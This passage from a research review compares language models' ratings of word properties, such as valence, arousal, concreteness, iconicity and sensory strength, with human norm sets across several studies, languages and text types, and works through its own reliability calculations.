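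The errors described so far might be common to all language models or specific to one. Kriegmair and Wulff separated the two by having ten open-weight models rate the same words five times each on 14 properties. They split every rating into parts:

$$y_{ijk}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\iota_{ij}+\epsilon_{ijk}$$

The rating of word $i$ by model $j$ on attempt $k$ is the overall average $\mu$ plus four terms. The first, $\tau_i$, is the models' shared tendency to rate that word high or low, and $\beta_j$ is the model's general tendency to rate high or low. The term $\iota_{ij}$, which the researchers call idiosyncrasy, is the model's tendency to rate that word higher or lower than the other tendencies predict. The last term, $\epsilon_{ijk}$, is random variation between attempts.

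Suppose model A rates the arousal of *gun* as 8 and *dentist* as 4, while model B rates both as 7. The overall average is 6.5. The average for *gun* is 1 point above that, the average for *dentist* is 1 point below, and A's average rating is half a point below. We would therefore expect A to rate *gun* as 7 (6.5 + 1 − 0.5). It rates *gun* as 8, so its idiosyncrasy for that word is +1. The same calculation gives A an idiosyncrasy of −1 for *dentist*, and gives B −1 for *gun* and +1 for *dentist*.

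Across the 14 properties, idiosyncrasy accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variance and the shared view for 32.1%, leaving about half for general tendencies and random variation. The idiosyncratic share was 4.8% for valence, 22.6% for arousal and 34.0% for gender association. So model ratings, like the human norm sets, agree much more closely on valence than on arousal. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the valence scores combine separate ratings of how positive and how negative a word is, while arousal was rated on a single nine-point scale.

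If the average shares hold for a typical property, two models would correlate at only about .66 even after unlimited repetitions (.321 / (.321 + .169), this report's calculation). Averaging ten models removes most of the idiosyncrasy, but not the mistakes that all the models share. If every model overrated the similarity of antonyms, for example, the decomposition would count that error as part of the common view.

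Some of the idiosyncrasy may also come from how models use the scale. The formula corrects for a model that rates consistently high, but not for one that stays near the middle. A model that ranked every word like the others but compressed its ratings would therefore appear idiosyncratic on the extreme words. Kriegmair and Wulff partly address this. They found that a model's deviations on one property were 1.7 to 3.4 times as predictable from its own deviations on the other 13 properties as from other models' deviations, which suggests something more specific than scale use.

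The researchers did not use human norms in the decomposition and compared the models with people separately. The correlations of .48 to .67 reported earlier are each model's average over all 14 properties, so a model with an average of .6 could do very well on valence and badly on another property. For all ten models, the average of five varied answers matched people better than one fixed answer did, by .032 on average.

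### What an average hides

Suppose half of a group rates a word's valence as 2 and the other half rates it as 8. The average is 5, the same as for a word that everyone finds neutral. A model that rates both words as 5 matches the averages perfectly, but its ratings don't show that people disagree about the first word.

Kello and colleagues tested whether models vary more on words that people disagree about. Four models each rated 390 words on 11 properties, repeating the task ten times with the lists reshuffled each time. For the newer models, about half the correlations between average human and model ratings were above .9. The correlations between human and model standard deviations ranged only from about 0 to .5.

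A model that gets the average ratings right will automatically get some of the spread right too, because raters have less room to disagree about words near the end of a scale. But with 33 raters, a human standard deviation is typically off by about an eighth of its value (this report's calculation, assuming roughly normal ratings), so even a perfect model couldn't reach a correlation of 1.

The source of variation in the model's ratings also matters. Setting the temperature to zero reduced this variation by only 18% to 25% for the GPT models, so most of it came from the other words in the list. People's ratings also vary because people have different backgrounds. The 2025 paper *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* compares asking a model to rate tweets repeatedly to asking one person several times, and found that the models' ratings varied less than those of different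 people.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) explains why correlating the variance of human ratings with the variance of model ratings isn't enough. If 20% of people call a text offensive and a model predicts 80%, the variance is the same (.2 × .8 = .16), but the model has the majority wrong. A researcher therefore also needs to compare the distributions themselves, for example the share of people who chose each point on the scale with the probability the model gave it.

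Predicting disagreement is difficult even for models trained to do it. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026), such models' predictions correlated with the actual variance at about .3 to .45. The models could identify items that people agreed on, but barely distinguished moderate from strong disagreement.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models' ratings of answers to open-ended questions correlated much less with human averages when people disagreed about the answers. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because an average of widely scattered ratings is noisier. Comparing the models with new groups of human raters on the same items would show how much of the drop is due to the models.

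A model's ratings may also match those of one group of people better than another. Mangiaterra and colleagues cite evidence that model ratings are closer to those of young adults than to those of children or people outside Europe. Most of the human ratings in their own study came from university students, so a high correlation with those ratings can't show how well a model would match other groups.

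## What the tests have found for other word properties, languages and texts

Language models match human ratings of concreteness and valence well in most studies, but match ratings of arousal, iconicity and some of the senses much less well. Most of these results are based on one set of human ratings per property, so a low correlation may come from the model, the human ratings or a difference between the questions that people and the model answered.

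### Words that children learn early

Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, took 695 English words from a checklist that parents use to report their child's vocabulary. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models rate the words on 21 properties, then compared the ratings with published norms. All four models had rank correlations above .82 for concreteness, imageability and how easily the human body can interact with a thing. Hagihara and Miyazawa report correlations below .48 for iconicity and arousal.

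Nearly every property had only one set of human ratings for comparison. For arousal it was the Warriner set, and the low result is surprising because Martínez and colleagues had found a rank correlation of .73 between the same norms and the same May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Faults in the human ratings can't easily explain why the same model did so much worse against them in one study than in another.

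The word lists may explain part of the drop, since early-learned words could vary less in arousal. But for this to lower .73 to .45, the spread of their arousal ratings would have to be less than half that of the full list (this report's calculation, assuming errors of the same size). The procedure also differed. Hagihara and Miyazawa put all 695 words into one prompt with instructions close to Warriner's, and averaged ten runs with the words in different orders. Martínez and colleagues sent each word separately, with examples for both ends of the scale.

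The models did worst on function words such as prepositions and conjunctions. People rated *in* and *more* as more concrete than *of* and *because*, while the models rated them all as very abstract. Miyazawa takes this to suggest that models "do not perceive these kinds of words the way we do" (University of Osaka, *Does artificial intelligence understand word impressions like humans do?*, 2026). That may be right, but a second set of human ratings for these words would help, because people might also disagree with each other about how concrete *in* is.

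Hagihara and Miyazawa also checked how the ratings relate to the age at which children learn the words. For ratings of how strongly a word is associated with babies, the correlation with that age was −.29 for humans and −.52 for GPT-4o. The researchers suggest that noise in the human norms could explain such differences. Noise alone could explain this one only if the human averages had a reliability of about .31 (this report's calculation), which seems too low. GPT-4o may partly be rating how early children learn a word.

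For arousal, the correlation with age was −.03 using human ratings, −.25 using GPT-4o's and +.25 using GPT-4o-mini's. Flaws in the human norms can't explain why ratings from two models made by the same company gave correlations with opposite signs.

### One model, two sets of arousal instructions

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives unusually good evidence of how much the instructions matter, because it uses two sets of human ratings for each of five properties. GPT-4 rated words for the Glasgow norms and again for a second set of norms, each time following the instructions given to the human raters. The table gives rank correlations.

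| | GPT-4 with Glasgow | GPT-4 with the second set | Between the human sets | Between GPT-4's two sets of ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .93 | .88 | .93 | .92 |
| Arousal | .63 | .43 | .62 | .54 |
| Dominance | .63 | .67 | .69 | .86 |
| Concreteness | .93 | .87 | .93 | .88 |
| Imageability | .91 | .77 | .89 | .83 |

GPT-4's two sets of arousal ratings correlate at only .54. The most likely cause is the difference in instructions, because the same model produced both sets and random noise should be small. The researchers set the temperature to zero and averaged four runs. This result supports the suspicion that sets of human arousal ratings differ largely because their raters answered different questions. However, GPT-4 rated words in long lists, and it may be more sensitive to wording than people are.

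The second set for arousal is apparently Warriner's, since its correlation with Glasgow matches the value Scott and colleagues reported. If so, two studies have given models a long list of words with something close to Warriner's original instructions, and both found correlations of about .45 or less, far below the .73 that GPT-4o reached with the shorter prompt. A low arousal correlation may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model's ability.

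### The senses and iconicity

Conde, González and colleagues (2025), in *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, compared eight models' ratings with human ratings of seven properties from the Glasgow norms and six from the Lancaster norms. For the Lancaster norms, people rated how strongly they experience things through touch, hearing, smell, taste, sight and sensations inside the body. Each property had only one set of human ratings. The models generally matched the Glasgow ratings better, and even GPT-4o, the best model, did much worse on the sensory ratings. The researchers suggest that the models' lack of bodily experience may explain this.

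Some of the shortfall may come from their prompts, which asked how much "you" experience something by, for example, tasting it. When Xu and colleagues tried the original Lancaster wording, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked about "human beings" instead.

The ratings for taste and smell are also very skewed, because most words have little to do with either. A rank correlation therefore depends mostly on the order of words with very low ratings, such as *Tuesday* and *justice*, and that order is unlikely to mean much. Pearson correlations give more weight to the few words with high ratings, and were considerably higher.

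Lack of a body can't be the whole explanation. Neither Google's Gemma-2-9B nor GPT-4o can taste, but Gemma gave *lemon* a taste rating of .01 out of 5, while GPT-4o gave it 4.49, close to the human average of 4.45. Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4's ratings of how easily people can grasp things correlated at .88 with human ratings.

A human benchmark for these properties is hard to find. Xu and colleagues note that no second set of norms is directly comparable to the Lancaster norms. They used the grasping norms as a substitute for a second set of touch ratings, but the two sets of human ratings correlate at only .55, presumably because grasping and touching differ. The correlation is therefore a poor guide to how well two groups would agree on touch itself.

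Their comparison of individuals is more useful. A single run of GPT-4 agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another on touch, taste, sight, internal sensations and actions of the hand and arm. It agreed less well on hearing, smell and actions of the other body parts. The test is lenient because one person's ratings are much noisier than GPT-4's, so GPT-4's lower agreement points to a real difference. But the human benchmark comes from only 105 pairs of people for each sense and 196 for each part of the body.

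Trott's data allow a rough estimate of how well humans agree on iconicity. Individual new raters' scores correlated at .37 with published norms. If those norms have a reliability between .7 and .9, the average of ten new raters should correlate with them at .70 to .76 (this report's calculation). Human disagreement therefore doesn't explain correlations below .48.

Hagihara and Miyazawa point out that the human raters said each word aloud before judging whether it sounded like its meaning, which a text model can't do. This is a plausible handicap, but GPT-4 reached .60 in Trott's study without saying the words aloud. Differences in the words and the procedure probably matter too.

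### Familiarity

Different sets of human familiarity ratings agree with each other well enough to be a useful benchmark. In the case study in their norming guide, Conde and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed with the MRC and Glasgow ratings about as well as those two human sets agreed with each other. However, Conde and colleagues had used both sets to look for good prompts.

The common-factor calculation used earlier for arousal can be applied to these three correlations. The model then correlates .90 with the shared factor, MRC .88 and Glasgow .91 (this report's calculation). On these numbers, the model measures familiarity as well as either human set. But the calculation can't reveal a problem here as it did for arousal, where there were three human sets, because a single factor can perfectly fit any three correlations as similar as these. The result doesn't extend to every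 model, since the small Llama 3.1-8B scored .20 lower even with its best prompt.

*Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* describes a much larger collection, with GPT-4o's familiarity estimates for over 400,000 English words and expressions. These estimates correlate at .72 to .87 with several sets of human ratings, and the human sets correlate with one another in about the same range. This is weaker evidence than a set-by-set comparison, because the model could correlate poorly with the human sets that agree best with the others.

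### German and Estonian

Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, asked GPT-4o-mini about German words, using German prompts. They compared its valence ratings with six sets of human ratings, all of which correlated above .80 with one another. Its ratings correlated above .75 with each set and above .80 with most. This is good evidence that the success on valence isn't limited to English or to one group of raters.

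The number of human sets can be misleading, though, because some sets overlap. The researchers list three sets of concreteness ratings, but one is a compilation that includes the other two and adds only older ratings of 1,698 words. An average over the three would count some raters twice.

Five of the six valence sets also covered arousal. The model's ratings matched people's ratings less closely for arousal than for valence, and people also agreed less with one another. The researchers take this as a sign that arousal may be an ambiguous concept. They also found that GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse than an older method that predicts ratings from word vectors (lists of numbers that represent how a word is used).

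However, the older method was trained on three collections of German ratings. Two of them are among the five test sets, and the third supplied many of the ratings in another test set. Its advantage may have the same source as that of the English model that Plisiecki and Sobieszek fine-tuned, which looked best on the ratings it was trained on. A fair comparison would use only ratings that the older method wasn't trained on.

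The benchmark is more informative for age of acquisition. GPT-4o-mini's estimates correlated at .84 with one German set and .71 with another, less than the human sets correlated with one another. The human sets included ratings of English and Dutch words, matched to German words by automatic translation. People agree closely on this property, even across languages, so the model's lower correlations are clearly due to the model. Fine-tuning on 2,000 human ratings improved the estimates.

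Results can be much weaker in smaller languages. *A multimodal transformer-based tool for automatic generation of concreteness ratings across languages* reports correlations with human ratings of .93 for English words, .85 for English multi-word expressions and .68 for Estonian expressions. The Estonian figure rises to .80 without certain items, but the researchers chose to exclude them after seeing the results, so .68 is the fairer number.

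### Ratings of whole texts

Researchers also use models to rate texts, often with only a few human ratings per text to check against. In *REGARD*, Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight Qwen3.6 to score short Russian answers for valence, arousal and dominance. Nineteen models had written the answers about 500 people, places, events and other subjects from post-Soviet countries. Fifteen people then rated 300 of the answers, with three people rating each one.

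The researchers measured agreement among these people with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much people's ratings of the same text differ, and $D_e$ is how much they would differ if someone shuffled the ratings across texts. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For numerical ratings, alpha is roughly the reliability of a single rating, so the Spearman-Brown formula can estimate the reliability of the average of three ratings. The last three rows of the table are this report's own calculations using this estimate.

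| | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha among people | .527 | .284 | .207 |
| Average of the two judges, with human averages | .845 | .565 | .513 |
| Expected for three other people, with human averages | .77 | .54 | .44 |
| Highest correlation that noise allows | .88 | .74 | .66 |
| Judges' correlation, corrected for noise | .96 | .77 | .77 |

The judges do slightly better on all three properties than three other people probably would. Noise in the human averages explains much, but not all, of the gap between valence and the other two properties. With only one set of human norms, we can't tell whether the rest comes from the judges or from the question.

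Chetvergov and colleagues conclude that the 19 models differ more in the arousal of their answers than in the valence. The two judges' arousal ratings of individual answers correlated at only .461, yet the judges ranked the models by average arousal almost identically (.93). The researchers see this as reassuring, but averaging over hundreds of answers removes only random disagreement, not any bias the judges may share.

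The judges gave an answer about the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh an arousal score of .50, apparently because of phrases such as "enormous contribution", while people gave it .25. A model that often writes like this would get a high arousal score from both judges even if readers found its answers calm. Comparing people's average ratings of each model with the judges' would test this, but the 300 answers include only about 16 per model.

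Hu and Choi (2026), in *Beyond Text*, found the same order of difficulty in conversations between actors. Their models read transcripts along with short descriptions of the speaker's volume, pitch and speed. For the best model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.3, concordance with human ratings was .78 for valence, .47 for arousal and .44 for dominance. Alpha among the human raters was .680, .304 and .271. Hu and Choi conclude that disagreement among the raters limits how well a model can do.

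The study compares its results with those of an earlier system that learned directly from the sound recordings as well as the text. On the same collection, that system reached .74 for arousal and .60 for dominance, though only .60 for valence. Unless the earlier test was much easier, noise in the ratings can't explain Llama's .47 for arousal. More likely, much of the arousal is in the voice, and a few words about volume and pitch don't convey it. The study used only one set of human ratings, and the best model had been trained on other ratings from that set.

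### Valence and arousal inside a model

Researchers can also look for valence and arousal in a model's internal activity instead of asking it for ratings. Hollowell (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 2 27B in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeating an earlier study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude wrote 205,200 short stories, each about a character feeling one of 171 emotions. Hollowell ran the stories through Gemma, averaged its internal activity for each emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. The result was a list of 4,608 numbers for each emotion.

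Principal component analysis then identified the directions along which these lists differ most. For 45 emotions that also appear in a 1977 norm set by Russell and Mehrabian, positions along the first direction correlated at .72 with human ratings of pleasure, and positions along the second correlated at .67 with ratings of arousal. The study of Claude had found correlations of .81 and .66.

Hollowell nevertheless counts only valence as replicated. The arousal direction no longer matched the human ratings when the analysis included only the 45 emotions, and its correlation with those ratings kept changing sign in earlier layers of the model. Gemma's representations of single words, before further processing, already gave a correlation of .48 for valence but only .18 for arousal.

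Hollowell also used a second set of human ratings, version 2.1 of the NRC lexicon, to test whether Gemma places emotions further toward the unpleasant end than human ratings predict. The lexicon covers 161 of the emotions, and Hollowell found no sign that Gemma does this. The arousal correlation of .67 comes from 45 words in one norm set (95% confidence interval .48 to .80). The NRC arousal scores could provide a second test. If the correlation were the same for all 161 emotions, the interval would narrow to about .57 to .75 (this report's calculation).
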